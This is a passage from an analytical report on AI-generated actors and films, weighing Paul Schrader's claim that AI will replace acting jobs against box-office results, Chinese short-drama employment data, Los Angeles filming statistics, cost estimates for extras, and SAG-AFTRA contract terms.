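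Screen Daily reported that the screenings in Cannes took place during the festival but were not part of it, and that Higgsfield held one of them at a cinema in the city. JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026) describes the film as tedious. Its critic attended by invitation, so these screenings barely count as a public release. He wrote that the characters' eyes showed they were AI-generated, the picture jittered and one character briefly acquired a British accent. He thought the character designs stayed fairly consistent, and admitted that he might have been fooled at first glance if nobody had told him the film was AI-generated. He blamed much of the problem on the dialogue, which came from a script that was apparently the only part written by people.

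### Ticket sales in China

*Sanxingdui: Future Past* is the film that most clearly fulfills Schrader's October 2025 forecast, because it had no human voices and opened in ordinary cinemas on October 23, 2026. It is also the best evidence of how paying audiences respond. Bona Film Group, a large Chinese company, produced the thriller, in which an archaeologist must save a future world enslaved by AI. *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for the first day.

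*China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the film had taken about $180,000, or 12% of its budget, by the following Monday. The cheapest tickets cost 20 yuan, or about $3, so Bona sold 60,000 at most. Even if all of those were for the first day, each screening would have averaged no more than six people, and the film ran all weekend. The total was still about eight times what the ticketing platform Maoyan had forecast on opening morning.

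Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public is highly sceptical of AI in major features. He is probably right, but this film doesn't prove it, because most films without famous actors flop, with or without human actors. A Chinese science fiction film with the same budget and a cast of unknowns would be a fairer comparison, and it might also have played to nearly empty cinemas.

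Before the film opened, people had bought only 80,000 yuan's worth of tickets (about $12,000). Hardly anyone could have seen the performances by then, so bad acting wasn't what kept people away. They may have disliked the trailer, the story or the idea of an AI film, or never have heard of the film. Iris Yang, who saw a free preview, said she wouldn't have paid to see it given the quality, but might pay for an AI film that matched *Avatar*.

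### Animation with human voices

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened on December 4. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) calls it the first major cinema release of a fully AI feature, but *Sanxingdui* had a much bigger release six weeks earlier, so the claim holds only for the United States. Zack London, who makes AI science fiction shorts under the name Gossip Goblin, directed the film, and Fable Studios, an AI start-up, produced it.

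In Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), London says his team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. People performed all the voices. According to Popular AI's *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (2026), the crew planned the camera work and the action and recorded the actors before anyone wrote a prompt. They threw out versions with a mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction. When the generated picture didn't match the voice, the editor recut one or the other.

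The musician Grimes recorded her part at home, stretching some words and cutting others short. She also let the makers use her likeness without payment, so her character is partly a digital replica. AI actors with human voices play the other characters.

Schrader would probably call this film, which uses voice actors, a hybrid. But using them may work better than leaving them out, as other films did, because a recorded line gives the editor a fixed rhythm to cut to. One early viewer praised the voice actors for creating "a real connection" with the characters.

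In *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, Camp (2026) collected the first audience reactions to the film and found them mixed. One person called it boring, with bad visuals. Another, who loves AI content, thought it looked beautiful but got sleepy because the story was weak. Camp couldn't confirm that any of these people had seen the film, and no critics' reviews had appeared.

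*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is due for a wider release on January 22, 2027. *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) calls it a possible test case for how audiences receive AI films. The test will be useful but easy, because the film comes with an audience that already likes AI video. Its producer, Edward Saatchi, says London's work has had more than a billion views. People are also used to animated characters that nobody mistakes for actors, an advantage *Three Guns at Dawn* will not have if its brothers are supposed to look real.

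### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood became famous without appearing in a feature film. The British studio Particle6, founded by the actor and producer Eline van der Velden, created the character. Before the Zurich announcement, van der Velden said she wanted Norwood to be the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. Performers including Emily Blunt and Whoopi Goldberg objected after Particle6 told the Zurich audience that talent agencies were interested, Woodbridge and O'Hare report, and the British actors' union Equity joined SAG-AFTRA in condemning the character. No agency appears to have announced signing her.

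People objected to the claim that Norwood, a generated character, was an actress, and to the idea that an agency might represent her alongside humans. They couldn't have been reacting to a bad performance in a film, since Norwood had "no film, no audience, no praise" at the time, as State of AI put it.

Stein (2026) reported on July 6 in *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut ‘Misaligned’* that Particle6 had cast the AI character Tilly Norwood in its own feature, *Misaligned*. The film is a comedy-drama set in the "Tillyverse", a surreal digital world in the cloud, according to IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026). Van der Velden called it "funny, chaotic and self-aware" in ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026). WSB-TV's *AI ‘actress,’ Tilly Norwood, cast in film ‘Misaligned’*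 (2026) describes the film as a hybrid made by both people and AI. As of early December, it does not appear to be out.

Norwood's film was announced fourteen months after the announcement about agents, and it is by the company that owns her. No outside producer seems to have hired her for a feature, which would be better evidence of demand. Her first role also avoids the hardest part of acting for a video model, because she plays an AI and audiences can take any stiffness or odd expression as part of the character. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* and *Sanxingdui* also concern futures shaped by AI. Audiences couldn't explain away the same flaws in a corrupt cop in a present-day crime film.

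### Short dramas on phones

AI actors already have a large audience in China's short dramas. According to Caixin magazine figures cited by Ganglani, more than 95% of the roughly 120,000 short dramas released in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, up from almost none a year before. Some cost as little as $3,000. The New Indian Express reports that AI short dramas had more than 200 billion views in September on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, or about 140 for every person in China.

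The 200 billion views are less impressive than they sound. A view may last only a few seconds, and apps usually count one per episode, so one person who follows two long serials could account for 140 views. The 95% figure measures what companies released, not what people watched. Some of the dramas are also animated. Even so, 200 billion views would be hard to reach if most people couldn't bear to look at AI characters.

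AI actors drew a huge audience in China in September but played to nearly empty cinemas there in October. The obvious difference is the price. One user of the Chinese site Weibo thought that *Sanxingdui* could become "legendary" if it were free to stream, but that nobody would pay for it yet. Length matters too, because an audience may forgive a face that can't sustain an emotion for two minutes when the plot has a twist every minute, but notice the problem in a slow scene in a feature. If that explains the difference, AI actors could take over a lot of cheap entertainment without much effect on films like Schrader's.

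### The label and the performance

People can dislike an AI actor because the performance is bad or because they know that AI made it. The difference matters for any forecast because better models should fix bad performances but may not win over viewers who object to the use of AI.

An animated segment in Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* looked a little off to Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, before he realised that it used generative AI, he told Cheng (2026) in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*. Other people attacked Roth online after he admitted using AI, and at least some of them must have been reacting to the admission itself. Cheng reports that data from the research firm NRG show wider opposition among young people, even though they have embraced AI in other parts of their lives.

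In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53% were not confident that they could. The question covered everything from news photographs to essays, so the results don't show how many people would refuse to watch an AI actor. Even a poll about AI actors would measure only what people expect to do, which can differ from what they do. Many people watch reality television, for example, even though they disapprove of it.

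In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-made pictures, each randomly labelled as the work of a human or an AI. People liked the pictures labelled as human work more and rated them higher for beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, differences between the pictures can't explain the gap. In a second study, the gap in liking and beauty depended partly on how much effort and how much of a story people saw in a picture.

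In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to tell AI poems from poems by famous writers. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment with 696 people, participants who were told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems higher than the human ones, but those who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower, whoever had written it.

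These results probably apply to film to some extent, but neither experiment involved acting. A good experiment on acting would show a human actor's scene and an AI version of it to two groups of viewers each, telling one group that the performer was human and the other that it was AI. Comparing the groups that saw the same version would measure the effect of the label, and comparing the versions under the same label would measure the effect of the performance. Reviews of AI films so far can't separate these effects, because every critic knew the film used AI.

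The sellers of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* act as if the AI label is the bigger problem. Saatchi tells doubtful cinema owners that "this is human-made," with a human team behind it, and London talks about the long weeks. This is sensible marketing if effort matters as much for films as it did for pictures. Ben Affleck, who directed the Netflix thriller *Animals*, has been less specific about how his film was made. Ganglani quotes him saying that he used AI "for lots of things" in it, but he was hesitant to identify them because films depend on illusion. Viewers can't rate a shot lower for being AI if they don't know which shots are. Schrader no longer has that option because he has publicized his plan.

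### The comparison with music

Music has had fully AI-made work in large quantities for longer than film has. Deezer, a French streaming service, reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up 1 to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, usually because someone used software to play the songs and collect royalties. If that proportion still held, real listeners playing AI-generated tracks would account for less than half of one percent of all streams.

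Poor sound doesn't seem to be why listeners avoid AI songs. In a 2025 survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer in eight countries, 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell AI songs from human ones in a short listening test, and 52% were uncomfortable that they couldn't. But the streaming figures don't prove that listeners are rejecting the AI label. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so fewer people come across them. Most songs uploaded by human musicians also get hardly any listeners, because they compete with so much other recorded music.

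A subscriber who tries a bad AI song loses three minutes and no extra money, while a filmgoer has to buy a ticket and give up an evening. An AI actor is also on screen for much of a feature, often in close-up, and the performance can fail at any point. Cinemas have too few screens for anyone to flood them with 90,000 films a day, but phones don't have that limit, as the Chinese short dramas have shown.

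On the other hand, AI may do less damage to a story than to a song. Many listeners want to believe that a singer has lived through the heartbreak in the lyrics, so a song loses something when the singer is an AI. Filmgoers don't expect actors to have lived through what their characters do. They already accept that the character is invented, so some of them may not mind much if the actor is invented too.

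## "Those jobs are gone": the evidence on actors' work

When Schrader said "Those jobs are gone, babe," he could have meant any of three things:

- Acting jobs have already disappeared. The evidence would have to show that producers hired fewer actors because they used AI, and not because they made fewer films or shot them elsewhere.
- The jobs will disappear. Employment records can't show this, but it helps to know how much AI actors save and what happened where producers already use them.
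- The jobs aren't worth defending. This is a judgment about values, though it depends partly on facts, such as what the jobs pay and whether actors need them to get better ones.

His words suggest the first, which is largely true of live-action short dramas in China, where much of the work disappeared within months. Los Angeles has also lost many film and television jobs, but mostly for other reasons.

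### Lost jobs in Los Angeles

*LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) summarises a report that Los Angeles County released in November. The county's film and television companies had an average of 92,454 people on their payrolls in 2025, down 36.3%, or about 53,000 jobs, from the peak in 2022. On its own, that drop might suggest that Schrader was right.

But AI actors could have affected only the last part of the period, because Google's Veo 3, one of the first video models to generate people talking with matching sound, came out in May 2025. The writers' and actors' strikes had stopped most American production for months in 2023. Streaming services were also cutting back after years of ordering more and more shows. The number of American streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025.

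Much of the work also moved elsewhere. Theatrical film production in the county fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the county attributes more than three-quarters of that decline to lost market share, which leaves less than a quarter for all other causes, including AI. A film that moves to London or Atlanta still employs actors, even if they aren't the same ones.

Figures for 2026 would be more useful, since AI tools are now much better. FilmLA, the nonprofit that handles film permits in the Los Angeles area, counts days of filming on location. These are its totals for July to September, mostly from *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026).

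| Type of production | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature films | 522 | 533 | +2.1% |
| Television | 1,441 | 1,400 | −2.8% |
| Commercials | 668 | 562 | −15.9% |
| Everything else | 1,749 | 1,676 | −4.2% |
| Total | 4,380 | 4,171 | −4.8% |

Total on-location filming in Los Angeles was nearly 29% below the five-year average, according to *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026). Much of that decline came earlier, as the total for 2025 was already 16.1% below 2024's, according to FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*. Feature filming, the kind of work Schrader was talking about, rose slightly in the latest quarter.

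Tax credits account for much of the filming that remains there. Film and television projects with California credits accounted for 505 days, up from 242 a year earlier. The credits also drew the CBS drama *Tracker* to Los Angeles from British Columbia. In *President Trump says ‘Hollywood is dead.’*, Bushman (2026) asked local film workers how they were faring a year after the state expanded the credits, and their answers included "a dying industry" and "incredibly uncertain." They may well be right about their own prospects, whatever the cause.

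### Why the statistics can't isolate AI

None of these numbers can rule out that AI is displacing actors. FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) defines a shoot day as one crew's permission to film within a 24-hour period. A day with 5 actors counts the same as a day with 500, so a producer could replace every extra in a film without changing the total. FilmLA's count also leaves out soundstages, where a lot of television comedy is shot.

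Payroll statistics count jobs by industry and don't record why a job ended. They also tend to count an actor who worked one day in the pay period the same as one who worked every day. Companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or to avoid mentioning AI if they expect a backlash.

Union earnings would be a closer measure of actors' work, but they also change for reasons unrelated to how many people work. Minimum rates rise 3% a year under the 2026 contract, so total pay could go up while the number of working days fell. Earnings also rise when the union gets more extras covered by its contract. SAG-AFTRA (2023) projected that its 2023 deal would add 10,700 covered days of work for extras a year. Many of those days would previously have gone to non-union extras, so union earnings would rise even without additional hiring.

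A better measure would be the number of extras and small speaking parts per shooting day, on films of similar size and type, before and after good video models became available. The union's benefit plans could probably calculate this, because producers pay a contribution for each covered performer. Neither the plans nor the union appears to have published such a count. Without one, we can say only that displacement in American film is probably happening in places but is too small to see in the totals.

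### What happened to short dramas in China

China's short-drama business provides much stronger evidence. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University employment report by 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), estimates that the business directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, before AI took over, for a total of 36.85 million working days. That is only about 53 days each, so it can't have been a full-time job for most of them.

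Live-action production fell sharply after the Spring Festival in February 2026, though sources disagree about by how much. *短剧行业寒冬* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, says that the number of new live-action short dramas fell 75% from a year earlier. It also says that the number of crews working in Hengdian, the country's biggest production centre, fell by only about a quarter in the first half of the year. In November, Yicai's *AI冲击下横店转型* (2026) put the drop in Hengdian's short-drama crews at 60 to 70%.

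The higher figures seem more likely. According to *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026), a report from China's national radio service, 央广网, companies released 128,000 short dramas in the first quarter and 95% were AI-generated. That leaves about 6,400 with human actors. During the boom, the platform Hongguo alone was adding 200 to 300 a day, or at least 18,000 a quarter. Some of these may have been old shows, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of new dramas with human actors has fallen by well over half.

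The actors who kept working were paid less. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that by July pay had fallen by more than 50% for leads and more than 80% on average for mid-level actors (cited in Chen, 2026, *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*).

AI was clearly a major cause, because some producers switched specific projects from actors to AI. The actor Xu Peng made almost ten short dramas between July 2025 and the following Spring Festival, according to the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly, or 新民周刊 (2026). A company had told him it would have two more for him after the holiday. In March he learned that it had laid people off, cancelled more than half of its live-action projects and switched several of the scripts to AI. He went home to Shandong province, where he sells vegetables at rural markets and posts videos about it.

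*AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), an Australian ABC News report republished by ChinaTechNews, describes a 26-year-old actress, Oksana, who had the same experience. Until this year she could work as much as she liked, but many of the companies she knew have stopped filming people. She is "obsessed" with AI dramas and falls asleep listening to them, but she thinks they are formulaic and that longer stories will always need human actors.

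But the industry had grown too fast before AI hit it. The number of short-drama crews starting work in Hengdian rose 237% in 2025, to 4,016, which implies about 1,200 the year before. A fall of 70% would take Hengdian back to roughly its 2024 level. Pay had also risen sharply. In late 2023, leads on the crews that 新民周刊 visited earned 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day, and by 2025 one big production paid its lead 70,000. Top leads now get around 10,000, according to 虎嗅网, still several times what leads earned in 2023. Work and pay would probably have fallen somewhat without AI, though not within a few weeks.

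Some producers have gone back to human actors. According to 央广网, several companies found that AI saved less than it seemed to, because staff had to generate so many takes and the characters' expressions were stiff. These companies now make two or three live-action dramas a month and use AI as an aid. An actress told 央广网 that filming had been picking up since June, though the November figures mean the recovery can't have gone very far. 新民周刊 also concluded after visiting Hengdian that the choice was not simply between people and AI. In Shangrao, a smaller production centre, Ding Junyan, who was born in 2007, was still getting about ten days' work a month in June, according to China Daily's *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy* (2026).

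The second reading of Schrader's sentence is that the jobs will disappear. The Chinese case mostly shows how quickly that can happen. It is weaker evidence about which jobs will go next, because viewers seem to forgive flaws in a short drama that they would notice in a feature.

### Background actors and the $180 question

Schrader has said the most about extras. In his May keynote at AI on the Lot, he described watching *Wicked* on a plane and wondering why studios paid extras "$180 a day when they look so plastic anyway," according to *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference*. He said producers also have to clothe them, feed them and listen to them complain about the heat, and asked, "Why don't we just make them?"

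His figure was out of date. The minimum for a union extra was $224 a day when he spoke and rose to $231 on July 1, according to the *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) from AMPTP, the studios' bargaining body. Non-union extras often earn less. *Wicked* was also an odd example, because most of the filming took place in England, where American union rates don't normally apply.

Hiring 100 extras for ten days at $180 a day each would cost $180,000. That understates what a producer would save by not hiring them, because it leaves out several large costs, but it also leaves out the cost of the AI crowd.

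Suppose the ten days produce 100 six-second shots with the crowd in them, or ten minutes of the finished film. The extras get the current minimum. On top of those wages, the producer pays 21.5% for pensions and health insurance, a rate listed in SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)*, and 7.65% in Social Security and Medicare taxes. For the AI crowd, suppose each shot takes 64 attempts, the rate Higgsfield reported for *Hell Grind*, and each attempt is billed at Google's 4K price for Veo 3.1. Two of the figures below are guesses: $120 per extra per day for food, costumes, make-up and additional staff, and $2,500 per shot for visual effects artists to fit the AI crowd in behind the real actors.

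| 100 human extras for ten days | Cost | AI crowd in 100 shots | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at $231 a day | $231,000 | Generating 6,400 clips | $23,040 |
| Pension and health contributions | $49,665 | Choosing takes, 320 hours at $50 | $16,000 |
| Payroll taxes | $17,672 | Fitting the crowd into the shots | $250,000 |
| Food, costumes, make-up, staff | $120,000 | | |
| Total | $418,337 | Total | $289,040 |

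The AI crowd saves about $129,000, which is a decent sum for a small film but less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $150 million that *Wicked* reportedly cost. The saving disappears if fitting the crowd into the shots costs more than about $3,800 per shot, which it could if the camera moves a lot or the actors push through the crowd.

The size of the crowd matters even more. The cost of human extras rises with every person, while an AI crowd of 1,000 costs about the same as one of 100. With these figures, AI becomes cheaper at around 70 extras, so a director who needs a dozen people in a diner would do better to hire them. Directors who need an army probably switched to digital crowds years ago. Films such as *Titanic* and *The Lord of the Rings* used them long before there were video models. The extras most at risk are therefore those in mid-sized crowds, such as wedding guests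 or passengers in a station.

If Schrader generates every frame of *Three Guns at Dawn*, he won't have to fit the crowd into live-action footage. His cost for these shots would then fall below $40,000, and he would be right about the money. But he was talking about *Wicked*, which has human leads, and the saving there is much less certain.

He also treats feeding and clothing extras as a nuisance, but it is somebody else's job. The 2026 contract adds a $35 daily payment for extras who arrive with their own period hairstyles or unusual make-up, and $21.50 for body make-up, according to Everyset, which sells software for managing extras. On many sets, professionals do the hair and make-up. Complaints about the heat are useful to an assistant director, because most of the extras who make them are standing in it for hours in a heavy costume.

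No public figures appear to show how many days of work American extras have lost to AI. Some expect the losses to grow. Chuck Slavin, a background actor who ran for president of SAG-AFTRA in 2025, told the Miami Herald that the union's new contract "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers." The effect is already visible in Hengdian. 央广网 reports that featured extras there used to earn up to 600 yuan a day and now earn 300, or about $45. The lowest-paid extras earn less than 100, according to the CCTV report that Chen cites. Yicai reports that Hengdian now charges tourists 388 yuan to appear in short dramas, which is more than a featured extra earns in a day.

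### Commercials and modelling

Actors in commercials ought to be easier to replace than actors in films. A 30-second advertisement needs only a handful of shots, and viewers don't have to follow a character through two hours of changing emotions. Union extras also earn more in commercials, at $466.60, about twice the film rate, according to XR Extreme Reach's *SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Session and Use Summary* (2026). In June 2025 the betting company Kalshi ran an AI-generated commercial during the NBA Finals that reportedly cost about $2,000.

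Commercials also had the sharpest fall of any category in the Los Angeles table, after falling by 21.5% in the previous quarter. This looks like displacement by AI, but Los Angeles may instead be losing commercials because it is an expensive place to film. Commercials don't qualify for California's tax credit, and film and television shooting without the credit fell by about as much, 17%, from 1,721 days to 1,428. Some of that fall came from projects moving into the subsidised group, so the comparison isn't perfect.

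The evidence from China is again more direct. China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reports that AI actors there are moving from short dramas into advertising. Li Xiaolong, a young actor and student at the Shanghai Theatre Academy, said that day jobs that used to pay more than 1,000 yuan (about $150) had become hard to get. He said producers like being able to change an expression by rewriting a prompt instead of filming again. This is one actor's impression of a market he is just entering, but it fits what was happening in Hengdian.

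Fashion brands have started using AI-generated models too. A Guess advertisement in the August 2025 issue of American *Vogue* featured one, and it was widely discussed because this was still unusual. Any loss of modelling work would probably be greater in catalogues and online shops, where most models earn their living and few customers would notice the change.

### Dubbing and voice work

Voice actors may be more at risk from AI than anyone who appears on screen, because they deliver only a recording, and software can now produce a good one. Audiences also don't usually see them. Zhu Zhili, who develops AI short dramas in China, told ABC News that his company generates the voices and music as well as the pictures. The director of *Dreams of Violets* supplied most of its voices himself and altered them with AI, doing work that would normally have taken several people.

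Good numbers on how much work actors have lost to AI are hard to find, partly because AI may do work that no actor would have been hired for. Dubbing is expensive, so most films and shows are never dubbed into most languages. When Amazon began testing AI dubbing in March 2025, it said it was using it on titles that would not have been dubbed otherwise. If so, no voice actor lost a job. But once viewers accept AI dubs of old films, streaming services have a financial reason to try them on new ones.

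Audiences don't always accept AI voices. In late 2025, Amazon added AI-voiced English dubs to several anime titles, including *Banana Fish*, and removed them after viewers and voice actors complained. But anime fans are unusually attached to voice actors, and viewers of a dubbed cooking programme might not have noticed the AI voices.

### Small speaking parts and leads

An actor with a few lines earns at least $1,283 a day under the current American contract, more than five times as much as an extra. Replacing that actor with AI saves more than replacing an extra, but it is also harder. A waiter who says two sentences to the lead has to look at him, react to him and wait for his answers. In a film with human leads, hiring someone for the day is usually simpler.

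Chinese pay figures suggest that mid-level actors fare worst when producers stop filming people altogether. They lost over 80% of their pay, while leads lost more than half. 虎嗅网 reports that one leading short-drama company signed more than 200 actors in 2025 and had released over 100 of them by July. A casting manager who had worked on nearly 100 projects the year before was down to fewer than ten.

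Well-known leads could also earn money from brands. By the end of May, short-drama actors had signed more than 40 brand deals, almost twice as many as in all of 2025. AI may have made well-known leads more valuable to advertisers, because fewer new actors were becoming famous. Du Guanru, a former actor who now directs AI short dramas, told the site that AI couldn't replace really excellent actors but would probably replace ordinary ones. He has some interest in believing this because he earns his living from AI dramas, but the pay figures support his view.

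Very few leading roles in American films have gone to AI so far. These displace actors only if somebody would otherwise have paid people to play them, and most were in films that probably wouldn't have been made with human actors. *Dreams of Violets* was too dangerous to film in Iran, and *Hell Grind* was an advertisement for Higgsfield's software. *Three Guns at Dawn* is similar, if Schrader is right that the project had died before he thought of using AI. He had already failed to cast the three brothers by then, whichever of his two explanations for that is right.

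### "Musicians are getting hit first"

Schrader said at Venice that musicians would be hit before actors. In May he had suggested that AI could replace the composers of music for true crime documentaries, according to Geo News. Replacement could plausibly start there, because such music has to be tense and unobtrusive, and few viewers could name its composer. A producer can also swap one piece for another without reshooting anything.

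But AI songs still get a tiny share of listening, and that share wouldn't reflect a drop in composers' commissions, which come from producers. So Schrader could be right about composers even if singers have little to worry about yet. His order doesn't hold in Chinese short dramas. When a company like Zhu's generates the pictures, voices and music together, the actors and the composer lose work on that production at the same time.

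### Crews and new work

A human actor creates work for the people who do hair and make-up, fit the costumes, cook lunch, drive the van and keep track of who is needed when. Some jobs exist only because there is a person in front of the camera. One is the stand-in, who takes a lead's place while the crew adjusts the lights and earns at least $270 a day in America. AI actors don't need to be lit, so a film that used only them would not need stand-ins.

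These workers also lost their jobs when Chinese producers stopped filming people. Ma (2026), in *China’s Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI*, reported collapsing demand for studio space, job losses and company closures by mid-March, weeks after the holiday. 虎嗅网 says nearly 80% of Hengdian's soundstages were empty in the first half of the year. Yicai reports that day rates for short-drama directors there have halved, whereas Schrader's argument treats the director as the person who benefits from AI actors.

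Los Angeles has lost some of the same kinds of businesses, such as prop houses and caterers. The number of film and television businesses in the county fell 17.2% between 2021 and 2025, but most of that decline came before AI could have had much effect.

AI production also creates work. Eline van der Velden, who created Tilly Norwood, says the character is generating work for Hollywood's creative workers and not taking it from actors, according to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the first half of her claim is true, because people still have to write, prompt, select and edit. *Sanxingdui: Future Past* took nearly 100 people more than two years to make. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes former animators, cinematographers and effects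 artists building systems to script, generate and revise short dramas.

Some of the new shows would never have existed without AI. Three people in their twenties or younger made *The Inverse Zone*, a hit Chinese thriller about monsters. In *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026), one of them says that small teams had little chance of making anything like it with a camera crew. The show therefore took no parts away from actors, and it gave its makers careers they probably couldn't have had before.

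But the new work is unlikely to make up for what the short-drama business has lost. Zhu says Chinese companies made 220,000 AI short dramas in the first half of 2026. If each took three people between three and ten days, that would be about 2 million to 6.6 million working days. The Peking University estimate implies about 18 million working days per half-year in 2025. If live-action work fell by 60 to 70% across the country, as it did in Hengdian, 11 to 13 million of those days were lost. These are crude estimates, but the AI dramas would need much bigger teams to replace the lost days.

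The new jobs may not last either. By Zhu's count, fewer than one in 200 of those dramas succeeded, and companies can't keep making so many shows that hardly anyone watches. The new jobs also mostly go to different people. A make-up artist can't easily become a prompt writer, and an actor's training is of limited use in choosing between 64 versions of the same shot, although Du's career suggests it helps somewhat. Other actors have left screen acting. Many of Oksana's friends have turned to livestreaming, and another former actor delivers food and parcels. Luo Xinyuan, a 21-year-old who came to Hengdian to act in short dramas, now plays a martial arts heroine at its theme park for nearly 13 hours a day in high season. She told Chen that the work is tiring but that she worries less about finding her next job.

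Los Angeles may face a similar problem. Online content was one of the few kinds of filming that grew there in the third quarter. It rose 16.3%, partly because more companies were making short dramas for phones. These dramas still use human actors, and the county wants to train more people to work on them, but this is the part of the business where AI replaced actors fastest in China.

### Whether the jobs are worth defending

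Schrader's remark about extras comes closest to the third reading. He thought they added little to *Wicked* and that paying and looking after them was a waste. The argument has some merit, since standing in a crowd is often dull and rarely leads to fame, and few people think a producer has a duty to hire humans for work that nobody will notice.

For the people who do it, though, background work is a day's pay and sometimes a way into the business. A young actor in a crowd can see how a set works and meet the people who hire for better parts. Clint Eastwood, whose successor Schrader wants to create with a prompt, began in the 1950s with tiny parts in Universal films, including an uncredited one as a laboratory technician in *Revenge of the Creature*. If AI takes the small parts and leaves the leading ones, actors will have fewer places to learn to play leads.

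Du may be right that AI can't replace excellent actors, but most of them started as ordinary actors, so this matters even to a producer who doesn't care about extras.

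## What union contracts, laws and awards rules say

No American law or union contract forbids a film without human actors, but several laws, contracts and awards rules could make *Three Guns at Dawn* more expensive, harder to own or ineligible for some prizes. The most demanding of these applies only if Schrader's production company signs a contract with SAG-AFTRA.

### The 2023 contract

The 2023 actors' strike ended with a contract that covered AI actors. Under its terms, in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), a character is a "synthetic performer" only if it meets four conditions:

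- The producer wants viewers to take the character for a real performer, and they would, but they couldn't identify it as any particular one.
- No human provides the voice.
- The character is not a digital replica.
- The producer has not hired anyone to play the role.

A producer who used an AI actor in place of a performer covered by the contract had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any." The words "if any" weakened the rule a good deal because the producer might end up paying nothing. The union also had no veto. If the producer ignored the rule, an arbitrator could award money but couldn't stop the film's release.

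Under a separate rule on prompts, if a producer asked a model for Denzel Washington's eyes by name and the character's eyes were recognisably his, the producer had to bargain with him and get his consent. If the mouth came from a second named actor, the producer needed that actor's consent too. The rule didn't apply if the prompt described the eyes without naming anyone, but a face that viewers recognised as Washington's would be a digital replica, which generally requires consent anyway.

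SAG-AFTRA had little reason to test any of this at first. In a 2024 bulletin for members, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica*, the union said it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers. It also noted that "consideration" can mean more than pay, so it could presumably have asked for something else, such as a promise to hire more people for other parts.

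### What changed in 2026

The current contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. Members ratified it with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

Before the talks, people in the business expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax". A producer who used an AI actor would pay a human's wages for the part into a compensation fund, which would remove much of the saving. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it because they weren't using AI actors yet and dislike agreeing to terms for technology with no track record.

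In their tentative agreement with the union, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances," according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). They also agree that they don't intend to put a "Synthetic", the new name for a synthetic performer, in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to follow a strict schedule for notice and bargaining. If they break these promises, the union can seek damages that may exceed what a human would have earned in the part.

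A producer also has to show that the AI actor adds significant value compared with a digital replica. A stunt being too dangerous for a person is therefore not a good enough reason to use an AI actor, because the producer could use a replica of an actor who has agreed to it and is getting paid.

The two sides didn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers usually mention things a human can't physically do, or characters who are themselves artificial. Tilly Norwood's film *Misaligned* would have a decent case on that basis, since she plays an AI.

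The case for using AI actors to play the brothers in Schrader's film would be weak. Actors have played corrupt cops and drug dealers since the first crime films. Schrader also spent years looking for humans to play these three, which is strong evidence that the roles "would otherwise be performed by a human." His remark that AI actors "need not be bankable" describes a benefit to the financing more than to the film. He could argue that AI actors add all of the film's value because it wouldn't exist without them. An arbitrator might accept that, but then any producer who failed to raise enough money could make the same argument, and the promise would mean very little.

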